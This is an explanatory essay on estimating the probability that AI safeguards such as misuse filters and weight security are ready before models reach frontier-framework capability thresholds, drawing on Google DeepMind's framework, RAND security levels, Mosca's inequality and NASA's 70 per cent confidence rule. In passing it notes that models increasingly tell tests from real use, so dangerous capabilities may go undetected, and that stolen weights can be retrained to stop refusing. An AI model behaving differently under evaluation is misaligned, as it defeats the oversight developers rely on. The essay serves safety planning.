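# Setting confidence levels for having AI safeguards ready before capability thresholds

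## Capability thresholds, safeguards and the question of timing

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer describes dangerous capabilities that its most advanced models might acquire and commits to safeguards for any model that acquires them. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a capable model, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons, or security that prevents theft of the model. A capability threshold is a level of ability, described in the framework, at which the developer must have stronger safeguards in place. Developers have written a good deal about where the thresholds lie and what should happen when a model reaches one, but they rarely state how likely they are to have a given safeguard working and tested by then.

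Public agencies that build spacecraft and warships have struggled with late delivery for decades, and several now estimate the probability that they will meet their commitments. NASA, for instance, commits many projects to a cost and a date that it estimates it has a 70 per cent chance of meeting. An equivalent rule for AI would require a developer to state the chance that a safeguard will exist before the capability that makes it necessary.

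### If-then commitments

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea of a frontier safety framework in 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), sixteen companies agreed at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to publish one, four more joined later, and twelve companies had published one by December 2025. Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds, nine contain conditions for halting a release, and eight contain conditions for halting development. Most of these practices remain voluntary, although Bengio, Clare and colleagues note in *International AI Safety Report* (2026) that a few jurisdictions have begun to require them by law.

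A threshold usually describes what someone could do with a model, and is rarely a test score. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, which METR reproduces, is typical. A model reaches it when it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Developers write these descriptions by working backwards from a threat model, which describes the steps that lead from a model's abilities to a catastrophe.

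People in the field call the resulting promise an if-then commitment. If a model has a given capability, the developer will apply a given safeguard or not release the model. The developer need not predict when a capability will arrive, or pay for expensive protection against one that may never come. But the commitment includes no lead time for building the safeguard, and some of the strictest promises concern safeguards that nobody has yet designed. OpenAI promises to halt development at its highest threshold, "Critical", until it has specified safeguards that would meet the standard. Microsoft writes that security practices need further work and investment before they can protect models at its own critical level. Even if a company sincerely promises to stop in those circumstances, it cannot estimate when it will finish a safeguard that it has not yet specified.

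### How Google DeepMind builds in a warning

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, shows how far the present approach addresses timing. Its main thresholds, called critical capability levels, are each defined as the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm along a foreseeable path. For example, a model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons when, in reference scenarios, it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale. For that level, the company recommends a security standard designed to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Version 3.1 also introduced lower thresholds, called tracked capability levels, for risks of significant but not severe harm.

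Google DeepMind runs early warning evaluations before the first external release of a new model, and again when a later version is materially more capable. It also sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level. When a model crosses the alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the documentation for a model released that February, explains that the company relies on a "safety buffer". If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model developed before the next regular test will reach the critical level.

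That assumption is about detection, and readiness requires an earlier alert. Suppose capability is measured on a single scale, with the critical level at C and the alert threshold at A. Models gain at most g points a month, and the company tests every T months. A model just below the alert threshold at one test can gain g × T points by the next, so the alert is guaranteed to come before the critical level only if C − A is larger than g × T. If engineers start work on the safeguard when the alert comes and need L months to build and test it, the gap must be at least g × (T + L). With tests every three months and five months of engineering, a gap worth six months of progress at the maximum rate gives warning in time, but the safeguard could be up to two months late.

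Google DeepMind gives no figure in its framework for the rate of progress or the engineering time. It reserves the right to test more often or move the alert threshold if faster progress shrinks the buffer, and it applies some safeguards before a model reaches any critical level. But it also says that the specific measures "may be determined when a T/CCL is reached" (the abbreviation covers both tracked and critical levels). It reasonably explains that nobody can always foresee which protections will suit models beyond the current frontier. The framework therefore contains neither a completion date for a safeguard nor a probability of having it in time.

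The buffer has a short and mixed record. In cybersecurity it has given advance notice. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) traces the first cyber alert to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro was above the same alert threshold in November 2025, as was Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, and the company judged both to be below the critical level. The buffer gave much less notice in the weapons domain, where the company could not at first rule out that the first model to cross the alert threshold, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had also reached the critical level. Further analysis satisfied the company that it had not. The company then revised its framework to weigh real-world harm more directly, and under the revised version Gemini 3 Pro fell below the weapons alert threshold. Google DeepMind kept safeguards running in that domain throughout, which is some reassurance, but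 the episode shows that a developer can change the threshold against which anyone would judge its readiness.

Scores can also change quickly from one test to the next. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, the average score rose from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro to 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro three months later, on a scale adjusted to human performance. Both results were below the alert threshold. The tests have also become less dependable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. A developer may not learn that a model has crossed a threshold until some time afterwards.

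### Confidence levels and percentiles

Project planners have standard terms for uncertain finishing times. For example, a builder planning a room conversion might have records of a hundred similar jobs, of which fifty took six weeks or less, eighty took nine weeks or less, and ninety took twelve weeks or less. Six weeks is then the P50, meaning that the job has a 50 per cent chance of taking six weeks or less. Nine weeks is the P80 and twelve weeks is the P90. If the builder promises to finish in nine weeks, the confidence level of that promise is 80 per cent.

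The higher the confidence level, the more time each extra percentage point takes. The three weeks between the P50 and the P80 add thirty percentage points of confidence, while the next three weeks add only ten. The builder might sensibly plan the work for six weeks but promise nine, keeping three in reserve for problems such as burst pipes and late deliveries. The same method works for money, with a P80 cost in place of a P80 date. One late room would not prove the builder's figures wrong, since an 80 per cent promise should fail one time in five. Checking the percentages takes a run of promises. AI developers have no records of a hundred similar safeguards to consult, so their early estimates would rest much more heavily on judgement.

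### Three different probabilities

The family's 80 per cent is the chance that the builder will finish within nine weeks. But they need the room ready before the grandmother comes home, and the hospital has not fixed a day. Suppose the doctors think she is equally likely to leave after six weeks or after twelve, so that her expected stay is still nine weeks. The room has a 50 per cent chance of being ready in the first case and a 90 per cent chance in the second. If her recovery and the builder's progress are independent, the chance that the room is ready for her is 70 per cent, ten points lower than if she were certain to leave after nine weeks.

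The room could be finished and still be unsafe if the new handrail can't bear her weight. If the family puts the chance of a sound handrail at 90 per cent, the chance that she comes home to a finished, safe room is 70 per cent of 90 per cent, or 63 per cent.

AI safeguards raise the same three questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another:

- Will the developer finish the safeguard by a stated date?
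- Will the safeguard be working and tested before a model reaches the capability threshold?
- Will the safeguard, once in place, stop the harm it is meant to stop?

Developers have given partial answers about dates. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, for instance, includes a goal for January 2027 that the company had "moderate confidence" of achieving. Developers have put far more work into the effectiveness of safeguards. Under Google DeepMind's framework, staff test the safeguards by attacking them, estimate the remaining risk and, for a model at a critical level, write a safety case, an argument others can assess that the risk is acceptable. The company's own governance bodies then decide. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises this reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

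The frameworks do not give a readiness probability, which is the stated probability that a named safeguard will be working and tested before a model reaches a named capability threshold. This can differ greatly from the probability of meeting a deadline. A team can meet every deadline and still be late because models improved faster than expected, or miss its deadline by months and still be ready in time because model progress stalled. Estimating the readiness probability requires a forecast of when the capability will arrive as well as a judgment about the engineering. Capability forecasts already have some place in AI policy, since the European Union's code of practice asks developers for them.

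### Why a promise to wait does not settle the matter

A developer whose safeguards are not ready can hold the model back until they are, and many developers promise something similar. In July 2026 Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said that if the company found a model reaching a critical level without appropriate safeguards, "then we would not be launching". She told Axios, in *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026), that the threshold had not yet been reached. On 30 September, Google did withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being and gave it only to a limited group, as AFP reported in *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

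Much of the danger from a model that crosses a capability threshold starts before release, so a late safeguard can do more than delay a product. If delay were the only consequence, the readiness probability would be mainly a commercial figure, though still a useful one. A developer that puts its readiness at 70 per cent is also telling its board and investors that there is a 30 per cent chance it will have to hold back a finished model, and they can decide in advance whether they would tolerate that.

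Theft is the clearest example of a risk that postponing a launch does not remove. A model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can be stolen as soon as training has produced them. METR points out that safeguards on a deployed model work only while the developer keeps the weights secure. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the company's filters and monitoring, and can retrain it to stop refusing requests. Security must therefore be ready earlier than the filters that protect a public product, and it needs its own readiness estimate. Google DeepMind makes security a condition of further development as well as of release, but it may accept a lower level than it recommends if it judges that level adequate, for example because other companies protect similar models no better.

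Developers also use their models before they sell them. For capabilities that outsiders might misuse, Google DeepMind requires deployment safeguards only when a model goes to people outside the company, and it relies on background checks and access restrictions for its own staff. That may be reasonable for weapons advice, but it is harder to defend as a general principle when the danger lies in the internal work itself. For AI research, the company does extend the requirement to high-risk internal uses, though not to further development. A model reaches the first AI research threshold when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress is substantially faster than historical rates as a result. The internal use has therefore already happened by the time the model meets the threshold, so safeguards need to be ready earlier. Such a model would also speed up progress toward every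 other threshold, leaving less time to prepare the safeguards due at them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) records no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research as of October 2026, but notes that some components of the work are becoming automated.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to describe how they review their safeguards when deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and how they secure unreleased model weights. It does not require them to state how likely their safeguards are to be ready in time.

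A company's promise to wait also binds nobody else. Google DeepMind says that some safeguards do society much less good unless every relevant developer adopts them. It recommends its highest level of security for models that could fully automate AI research, on the understanding that the whole field must adopt it. When Google DeepMind decides whether a release is acceptable, it may take into account that other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, since its own model would then add little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but it means that one poorly protected model can loosen the release conditions for those that follow. A safeguard could be ready well before Google DeepMind's own model reaches a threshold and still come months after a rival's model has reached it, so a readiness probability has to specify whose model it refers to.

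## Calculating the probability that a safeguard is ready in time

Once a developer has specified whose model it is considering, the readiness probability depends on two uncertain times, both measured from today. T_c is the time until a model reaches the capability threshold, and T_s is the time until the safeguard is working and tested. The readiness probability is P(T_s < T_c).

T_s needs a careful definition, because engineers can finish a safeguard well before anyone has good reason to trust it. A safety case is one way to mark the end of testing. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) describes a process in which the developer writes the argument, a reviewer examines it, and a board or regulator decides whether to act on it. T_s should include the time for all three steps. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, gives a more exact test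 for the security of model weights. It counts a security level as reached when the developer has a 95 per cent chance of defeating a given class of attacker that tries to steal the weights in under two months. A developer could include that 95 per cent in its definition of "working" and separately estimate when it will meet that definition.

Developers that follow existing guidance would already have rough estimates of both times. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies that trail the leading developers, provides for periodic forecasts of when models will reach the thresholds that trigger its stricter measures, and for a published roadmap of security levels timed to match expected advances in capability. It does not combine the forecasts and the roadmap into a probability.

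### Mosca's inequality

Cryptographers have faced a similar race for years. A sufficiently large quantum computer could break much of the encryption now in use, and organisations need time to replace it. *Post-Quantum Cryptography Algorithms Standardization and Performance Analysis* (2022) credits Michele Mosca with a simple rule for deciding when to start. Let X be the number of years for which data must stay secret, Y the years that the migration to new encryption will take, and Z the years until the quantum computer arrives. An organisation must act now if

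X + Y > Z

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for ten years, migrating to new encryption takes five, and a computer that can break the current encryption arrives in twelve. The secrecy period and the migration add up to fifteen years, so the hospital is three years late. The secrecy period counts because an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once the computer exists.

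Most AI safeguards have no counterpart to X. A misuse filter, for example, only needs to work from the day the model becomes dangerous. The calculation then compares only Y with Z, or T_s with T_c. Weight security is a partial exception, because someone who steals a model just below a threshold may be able to push it over with better prompts, added tools or further training. In a sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues allow for something like this with a buffer for a year of expected improvement from prompting and the software around a model. A developer that takes the risk seriously would want its security ready some months before the threshold.

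Mosca's rule uses three fixed numbers, and people who apply it have dealt with the uncertainty in different ways. *Quantum-Ready Secure WAN* (2026) tries arrival times of 5, 10 and 15 years and treats them as planning scenarios, not predictions. *Quantum Horizon* (2026), a study of Bitcoin and Ethereum, varies the start date and the speed of adoption. A migration that began in 2026 finished around 2029 to 2031, years before a quantum computer arriving in 2035. The migration finished too late only when it started around 2033 and the quantum computer arrived early, although a finer set of scenarios would have produced other failures. Such scenarios show which assumptions matter, in this case the start date, but a planner cannot get a probability from them without deciding how likely each one is.

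The choice of timing model affects the advice. *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (2026) cites a comparison of four families of model that gave conflicting recommendations, partly because they represented the quantum computer's arrival differently. *GAUGE* (2026) replaces the fixed Z in Mosca's inequality with a probability distribution, and reduces to the inequality when there is no uncertainty. Any published deadline therefore implies a percentile of that distribution. Similarly, a developer that promises a safeguard by next July implicitly accepts some probability that the capability threshold will be reached before then, even if nobody in the company has calculated it.

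### The lognormal case

To turn two uncertain times into one probability, a forecaster has to choose a probability distribution for each. The lognormal distribution is convenient. A time is lognormal if its logarithm follows the normal distribution, or bell curve. A lognormal time can never be negative, and its errors are proportional, so a project is as likely to take more than twice its median time as less than half. Long delays are therefore more likely than equally large early finishes, which suits most engineering.

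The derivation takes three steps:

1. The safeguard is ready in time exactly when ln T_c − ln T_s is greater than zero.
2. If the two logarithms are jointly normal, their difference is normal too. Its mean is ln(m_c/m_s), and its variance is σ_c² + σ_s² − 2ρσ_cσ_s.
3. The chance that a normal quantity exceeds zero depends only on how many standard deviations its mean lies above zero.

The readiness probability is therefore

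P = Φ( ln(m_c/m_s) / √(σ_c² + σ_s² − 2ρσ_cσ_s) )

where:

- m_c and m_s are the median times, or P50s, for the capability and the safeguard.
- σ_c and σ_s are the standard deviations of the logarithms, which measure how uncertain each time is.
- ρ is the correlation between the logarithms, from −1 to +1. It is positive if an early capability tends to come with an early safeguard.
- Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. Φ(0) is 50 per cent and Φ(1) is about 84 per cent.

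Most people find it easier to estimate a range than the standard deviation of a logarithm. If an expert gives an 80 per cent range from the P10 to the P90, σ is ln(P90/P50) divided by 1.28, because a normally distributed quantity has a 10 per cent chance of being more than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A developer thinks its models will reach a threshold in 18 months, with an 80 per cent range of 9 to 36 months. Its engineers expect to finish and test the safeguard in 12 months, with an 80 per cent range of 8 to 18. The two times are independent, so ρ is zero.

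The capability range gives σ_c = ln(36/18)/1.28, or about 0.54, and the safeguard range gives σ_s = ln(18/12)/1.28, or about 0.32. The numerator of the fraction is ln(18/12), or about 0.405, and the denominator is √(0.54² + 0.32²), or about 0.627. The mean gap is therefore about 0.65 standard deviations above zero, and P is about 74 per cent.

The company expects the capability in month 18, but it has an even chance of arriving earlier. A manager who compared only the medians and saw six months to spare would therefore be too optimistic. So would one who reported 90 per cent confidence to the board because the safeguard has a 90 per cent chance of being ready by month 18.

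| Change to the example | Readiness probability |
|---|---|
| No change | 74% |
| Safeguard median of 8 months | 90% |
| Safeguard median of 6.4 months | 95% |
| Safeguard certain to take exactly 12 months | 77% |
| Capability certain to arrive at exactly 18 months | 90% |
| Correlation of +0.5 | 81% |
| Correlation of −0.5 | 71% |
| Capability median of 9 months | 32% |

To reach a 90 per cent probability of being ready in time, the developer has to cut the safeguard's median completion time by a third. Better scheduling alone, even if it guaranteed completion in exactly 12 months, would raise that probability by only three percentage points, because about three-quarters of the variance comes from the capability forecast. The developer would do better to start sooner or choose a simpler safeguard that it can finish faster.

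The formula also assumes that both events will eventually happen. If there is a 10 per cent chance that nobody can build the safeguard, the probability that it is ready in time falls from 74 per cent to 67. If there is instead a 10 per cent chance that models never reach the threshold, the probability rises to 77 per cent. The first adjustment could be much larger at the highest thresholds, because nobody has designed some of the safeguards needed there. A developer with a detailed work plan could replace the formula with a computer simulation of the project, as NASA does, but an outsider can check the formula in a minute.

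### What could make the two times move together

Independence is a doubtful assumption for AI, because the same advances can speed up work on both capabilities and safeguards. In Dean's scenario, automated research lets the leading company share its secrets with far fewer employees, and AI systems take over much of the surveillance. China also steals the most advanced American model, and the US government then helps strengthen security. In both cases, fast progress in capability brings faster progress on safeguards, so ρ is positive. A shortage of computing power that slowed all research would also make ρ positive.

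Other pressures lower ρ. Nevo points out in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that attackers can use new AI tools at once, while defenders often have to evaluate them, get approval and coordinate before installing them on critical systems. An advance in AI may therefore raise the security standard before it helps defenders meet it. Nevo also argues that a company that invests heavily in security when its competitors don't puts itself at a disadvantage. If a race between companies speeds up capability research and draws engineers away from security, safeguards will tend to be late when capabilities are early, and ρ will be negative.

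Nobody has the data to measure ρ, but this may not matter much, since moving ρ from −0.5 to +0.5 in the example changes the probability by only ten points. A positive correlation can raise or lower the probability. It narrows the uncertainty about the gap between the two times, which moves the probability further from 50 per cent, whichever side it is already on. With a capability median of 9 months, the safeguard is probably late, and a correlation of +0.5 lowers its chance of being ready in time from 32 to 27 per cent.

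An error in the median distorts the result much more. If a developer gave equal weight to two forecasts, one with a median of 18 months and the other with a median of 9, its readiness probability would be 53 per cent. So accurate capability forecasts matter more than any refinement of the formula.

A developer that expects AI to speed up its work should adjust the medians to reflect this and keep ρ for surprises. The medians enter the formula only as a ratio, so halving both would leave the probability at 74 per cent. But if AI halves the median time to the capability and shortens the median time to the safeguard by only a quarter, perhaps because construction and vetting still go at human speed, both medians become 9 months and the probability falls to 50 per cent.

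### Several safeguards at once

A dangerous model usually needs more than one safeguard. A developer might require misuse filters, monitoring and weight security before it considers itself ready, and a strong safeguard does not make up for a missing one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, concludes that within security, extra investment against malicious code likewise does not close a gap in physical security.

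Suppose three safeguards each have a 90 per cent chance of being ready in time. If they are independent, the chance that all three are ready is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. If they are not independent, the chance can be anywhere from 70 to 90 per cent. It is 90 per cent if the safeguards always fail together, and 70 per cent if no two ever fail together, because their 10 per cent chances of failure then add up to 30 per cent.

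In practice the three outcomes are likely to be positively correlated, because all three safeguards must be ready before the same T_c. If the capability arrives early, all three may be late, even if the teams work independently. In the worked example, each safeguard has a median of 8 months, which makes it 90 per cent likely to be ready in time. If the three teams work independently, the joint probability is about 82 per cent. To raise it to 90 per cent, the developer would need about 95 per cent for each safeguard, which requires a median of about 6.4 months. A board that received three separate reports of 90 per cent could easily think the whole package had reached that level.

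The shared deadline also makes backups less useful. If any one of the three safeguards would be enough, and their chances of being ready in time were independent, the probability of having at least one ready would be 99.9 per cent. Because all three have the same deadline, T_c, it is only about 97 per cent. Most of the roughly 3 per cent chance that none is ready comes from the possibility that the capability arrives very early.

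### How long strong security for model weights takes

Several researchers have estimated how long it takes to secure model weights, which gives some idea of realistic values for T_s. A 2024 RAND report drew on interviews with 32 experts and set out five security levels. A system at Security Level 3 (SL3) can probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders. A developer at SL5 could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states.

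RAND judged that developers could carry out most of its urgent recommendations within about a year if they made them a priority. These included keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. Measures against the most capable attackers might take much longer, for example five years. SL5 was not possible at the time, and would require new hardware and probably help from the national security community. The SL5 benchmark also includes eight independent layers of security, compared with two at SL3. Once built, the layers back each other up, but a developer has to finish all eight to meet the benchmark.

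RAND's experts broadly agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed sharply about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Two people could therefore agree on every date in a construction plan and still disagree by years about when the security will work, or about whether it ever will.

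Estimates from 2025 were shorter, but they depended on a major effort that had not yet happened. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group called the SL5 Task Force, said the group aimed to make SL5 available to American developers within three years. She thought they would need it in one to two years and were "not on track". Nevo, lead author of the RAND report, still considered such protection years away and proposed a government-led sprint lasting two to three years. Dean modelled a move from SL3 to SL5 in about 12 months.

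Dean's figure is the least useful as a general estimate because it assumes a top-priority government effort and AI with superhuman skill in cybersecurity, and it starts from SL3. In May 2025, Thiergart informally assessed that most leading developers were only finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. Respondents in the security workshops Dean polled showed some agreement that SL5 would take more than six months even with the highest level of government help.

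None of these figures comes with a percentile, so a reader cannot tell whether "three years" is a P50 or a P90. They can still illustrate how the readiness probability changes with the median. If the safeguard in the worked example had a median of two years, with the same proportional uncertainty, the readiness probability would be 32 per cent. With a median of three years, it would be about 13 per cent.

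By August 2026 part of the technical problem looked more manageable. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for SL5 facilities that developers or governments could build with proven technology. The facilities would run trained models with limited connectivity, fixed software and little physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and urges work on detailed designs and prototypes. This could shorten T_s considerably if a developer is willing to keep a model in such a facility after training. It would help much less if a company wants to protect weights during training and research and also sell a product over the internet.

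Meanwhile, companies are quickly building ordinary data centres. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the policy institute IAPS, draws on input from 21 experts and concludes that these centres are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. IAPS also notes that security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the start than to add later, and that some can only be included from the start. A developer that waits for an alert before starting security work may therefore need more time to finish it than one that started while designing the building.

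The usual remedy is to do the slow work in advance. RAND's 2024 report advises developers that may need several security levels within a few years to identify the slowest measures and begin them in parallel with the easier ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a plan to do enough preparation that developers could activate SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. With a median of six months, the readiness probability in the worked example would be 96 per cent. But that figure applies only once the preparation is complete, and any months a company spends deciding whether to activate the security also count towards T_s. The institute thinks that without such an effort, models will probably reach the thresholds for automated AI research before SL5 exists, which means a readiness probability below 50 per cent.

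## NASA's 70 per cent rule

Since 2009 NASA has required its large projects to state a probability with their estimates, which the estimates for AI security lacked. Before NASA commits to building a spacecraft, the project team must estimate the chance of finishing both within a given cost and by a given date. NASA calls this probability the joint cost and schedule confidence level (JCL), and it normally commits to a cost and date with a JCL of 70 per cent. NASA's deadlines are calendar dates, so the rule concerns only T_s and has no counterpart to T_c, the uncertain time until a capability arrives. But NASA has applied the rule for long enough that outsiders can compare the agency's commitments with the results.

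### From PERT to the joint confidence level

NASA first put ranges on its estimates in the 1960s, using the Program Evaluation and Review Technique (PERT). Planners estimated an optimistic, a pessimistic and a most likely cost for every element of a schedule. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NASA's Joint Cost and Schedule Confidence Level Process* (2015), the agency dropped PERT in 1967 because it did not think the effect on accuracy justified the expense.

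Over the following decades NASA's large projects usually cost far more than planned. The auditors found that 21 of the 22 projects over $250 million in the 1980s exceeded their budgets, and costs grew by an average of 87 per cent. In the 1990s, 12 of 15 did, and average growth was 95 per cent.

In 2002 NASA recommended that projects state their likelihood of success when they asked for money. Two years later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, urged NASA to build risk and uncertainty into its cost models, and NASA began requiring 70 per cent confidence in cost. More projects adopted the rule after NASA's head insisted on it for Constellation, a programme to return astronauts to the Moon that NASA cancelled in 2010.

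NASA's original policy covered only cost, so a team could make its budget look safe by assuming an unrealistically short schedule. Bitten and Hunt, in *Assessing the Impact of Confidence Levels in Funding and Budgeting NASA Science*, describe this as one of the policy's two weaknesses, the other being that managers tend to spend whatever they receive. To address the schedule problem, NASA required a joint estimate of cost and schedule from 2009. To address the spending problem, it divided the reserve between the project and headquarters.

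The main analysis takes place when a project has a preliminary design and needs approval to build. It is compulsory for projects that will cost more than $250 million over their whole life. NASA then sets two commitments:

- The agency baseline commitment, normally at the 70 per cent level, is the cost and date that NASA gives to Congress and the White House budget office.
- The management agreement, normally at the 50 per cent level or higher, is the smaller budget and earlier date for which the project manager is accountable.

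Senior officials can approve lower confidence levels. The House appropriations committee complained in 2011 that these exceptions undermined the policy and urged NASA to hold every project to 70 per cent.

### Simulating a project thousands of times

A JCL analysis is a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer runs through the same project thousands of times with different luck each time. The team prepares it in four steps:

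1. **Schedule.** The team lists all the remaining tasks until the spacecraft is in operation, and records which tasks must finish before others can start.
2. **Costs.** It attaches a cost to each task. Some costs, such as materials, stay the same however long the task takes, while others, such as salaries, grow with every month of delay.
3. **Ranges.** It gives each duration and cost an optimistic, a most likely and a pessimistic value. It also estimates how strongly the tasks tend to vary together.
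4. **Discrete risks.** It adds specific events that may or may not happen, such as a failed vibration test, each with a probability, a cost and a delay.

In each run, the computer draws a duration for every task and determines by chance which risks occur. A risk with a 20 per cent probability occurs in about a fifth of the runs. The computer passes each delay on to the tasks that depend on it, then records the run's finishing date and total cost.

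The simulated dates are often later than the original plan, even if every estimate is fair. Suppose engineers cannot begin assembly until two instruments arrive, and each has an even chance of arriving on time. If the arrivals are independent, assembly starts on time in only a quarter of the runs. This effect helps explain why a plan with no allowance for risk usually has much less than a 50 per cent chance of success. Bitten and Hunt put NASA's earlier budgets, which relied mainly on a project's initial estimate, at about the 20 per cent confidence level.

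Analysts plot every run as a point on a chart, with the finishing date along the bottom and the cost up the side. The JCL for a given date limit and cost limit is the share of points that fall within both. Ten invented runs are enough to show how this works.

| Run | Months to finish | Cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 88 |
| 2 | 36 | 92 |
| 3 | 37 | 104 |
| 4 | 38 | 95 |
| 5 | 38 | 97 |
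| 6 | 39 | 99 |
| 7 | 41 | 98 |
| 8 | 44 | 100 |
| 9 | 45 | 113 |
| 10 | 50 | 126 |

With limits of 40 months and $100 million, six runs meet the date and seven meet the cost, but only five meet both. The JCL is 50 per cent, although the separate confidence levels are 60 per cent for schedule and 70 per cent for cost. Moving the limits to 41 months and $104 million raises the JCL to 70 per cent. So does allowing 44 months and keeping the cost limit at $100 million. NASA's analysts draw a "frontier curve" through all the pairs of limits that give the required JCL, and managers can choose any pair on it.

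The team can also remove a risk from the model and run it again to see whether preventing that risk is worth the money. But the answer is valid only for the day of the analysis. If costs or dates change later, the team needs a new model, and some teams told the auditors that theirs had taken several months to build.

For an AI developer securing model weights, the discrete risks might include a failed penetration test or a late hardware delivery. The finishing dates from the runs would give a full distribution for T_s.

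### The money between 50 and 70 per cent

The project manager controls the money up to the 50 per cent level. The mission directorate, the part of headquarters responsible for a group of missions, holds the difference between the 50 and 70 per cent levels. It can give that money to the project if necessary, or to another project that needs it more.

Pooling budgets can make a group of projects much more likely to stay within its total budget than any one project is to stay within its own. If sixteen independent projects each have an expected cost of $100 million and a standard deviation of $20 million, and costs follow a normal distribution, the 70 per cent budget for each is about $110.5 million. If headquarters can move all unspent money between projects, the combined budget has about a 98 per cent chance of covering all sixteen. If every manager spends the full budget regardless, headquarters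 has nothing to move, and the chance that no project needs more is 0.7^16, or about 0.3 per cent. Real projects benefit less from pooling because very large overruns are more common than a normal distribution implies and several projects can run into trouble for the same reason.

Bitten and Hunt explain that the reserve is divided because a manager with extra money tends to find a use for it, such as one more test. The pool therefore only works if someone else holds part of the reserve. An AI developer could likewise hold back money or engineers and assign them to whichever safeguard ran into difficulty. It could not do the same with time, because finishing the misuse filters two months early would not give the team working on weight security two more months before the capability arrives.

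NASA's Office of Inspector General found that the agency had little reason for choosing 70 per cent in 2009 beyond its earlier practice. Two cost analysts, Bitten of the Aerospace Corporation and Hunt of NASA, later tested the choice by simulating two decades of missions at different confidence levels. In their model, one mission's overrun could delay the start of others or temporarily reduce their funding.

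For a mixed group of small, medium and large missions, budgets at the 20 per cent level led to total costs 47 per cent above plan, and about three-quarters of the missions overran by enough to require a report to Congress. At the 70 per cent level, costs were 11 per cent above plan and fewer than a quarter of missions overran by that much. NASA can plan fewer missions at once when it budgets more for each, but the number launched in twenty years was almost the same at every budget level from 55 to 70 per cent. Bitten and Hunt therefore favoured the 70 per cent level. Budgeting at that level but giving each project only enough for the 50 per cent level, with headquarters holding the rest, also performed well, so they judged NASA's existing policy sound.

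The result depended on the mix of missions. When all the missions were identical, budgeting at the 55 per cent confidence level and funding at the 40 per cent level performed best. A single flagship mission might have cost least with a budget at or below the 50 per cent level. The best percentage depends on whether an agency can reuse spare money and on how much harm an overrun does. Getting a safeguard only after a dangerous capability has arrived could do much more harm than launching a satellite late, so the argument for stopping at 70 per cent does not apply to AI.

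### What the auditors found in 2015

By 2015 NASA had completed JCL analyses for 22 projects worth more than $49 billion, and ten of them had launched. Four cost less than their baselines, one matched its baseline and five cost more, but only two of the overruns were above 10 per cent. In the decade before the rule, 17 of 20 large projects had exceeded their budgets and average cost growth was 53 per cent. The Office of Inspector General called the new figures a marked improvement and thought the policy was having a positive effect.

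The comparison makes the rule look better than it was. For three of the ten projects, NASA carried out the analysis only when it replaced an earlier baseline. The Mars Science Laboratory, which took the Curiosity rover to Mars, finished within 3 per cent of its replacement development baseline of $1.72 billion, but its 2006 baseline had been $969 million. The launched projects were also mostly smaller and simpler than those still in development. Managers of MAVEN, a Mars orbiter that finished 17 per cent under budget, credited stable leadership, mature technology and an early understanding of the risks.

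The ten results allow a rough check on calibration. A project with a 70 per cent chance of meeting both its cost and its date has at least a 70 per cent chance of meeting its cost, so about seven of the ten should have stayed within cost. Five did. If each project's chance was 70 per cent and the projects were independent, five or fewer would stay within cost about 15 per cent of the time. NASA may also have approved some baselines at confidence levels other than 70 per cent. Ten projects are too few to show whether NASA overestimated its projects' chances.

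The auditors had stronger evidence about the quality of the inputs. They examined nine of the 22 projects closely and found that five had significant weaknesses in scheduling, risk assessment or cost estimating. One of the five was Orbiting Carbon Observatory-2, a replacement for a satellite that NASA had lost in 2009 when its Taurus XL rocket failed. The team planned to use the same type of rocket but left launcher problems out of its first analysis. After another Taurus XL failed in 2011, NASA had to change rockets, and the project's life-cycle cost rose from about $350 million to $468 million.

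On ICESat-2, a satellite that measures ice sheets, analysts collected the ranges by interviewing team members, few of whom understood what uncertainty meant in a JCL analysis. Independent reviewers gave the project data on overruns in similar missions, but the project chose not to use it. The project underestimated the effect of schedule uncertainty, particularly for its main instrument, by about $120 million. Staff on LADEE, a lunar orbiter, were too optimistic about their own parts of the mission and reported too few risks. An outside estimate that drew on earlier missions added $27 million and eight months.

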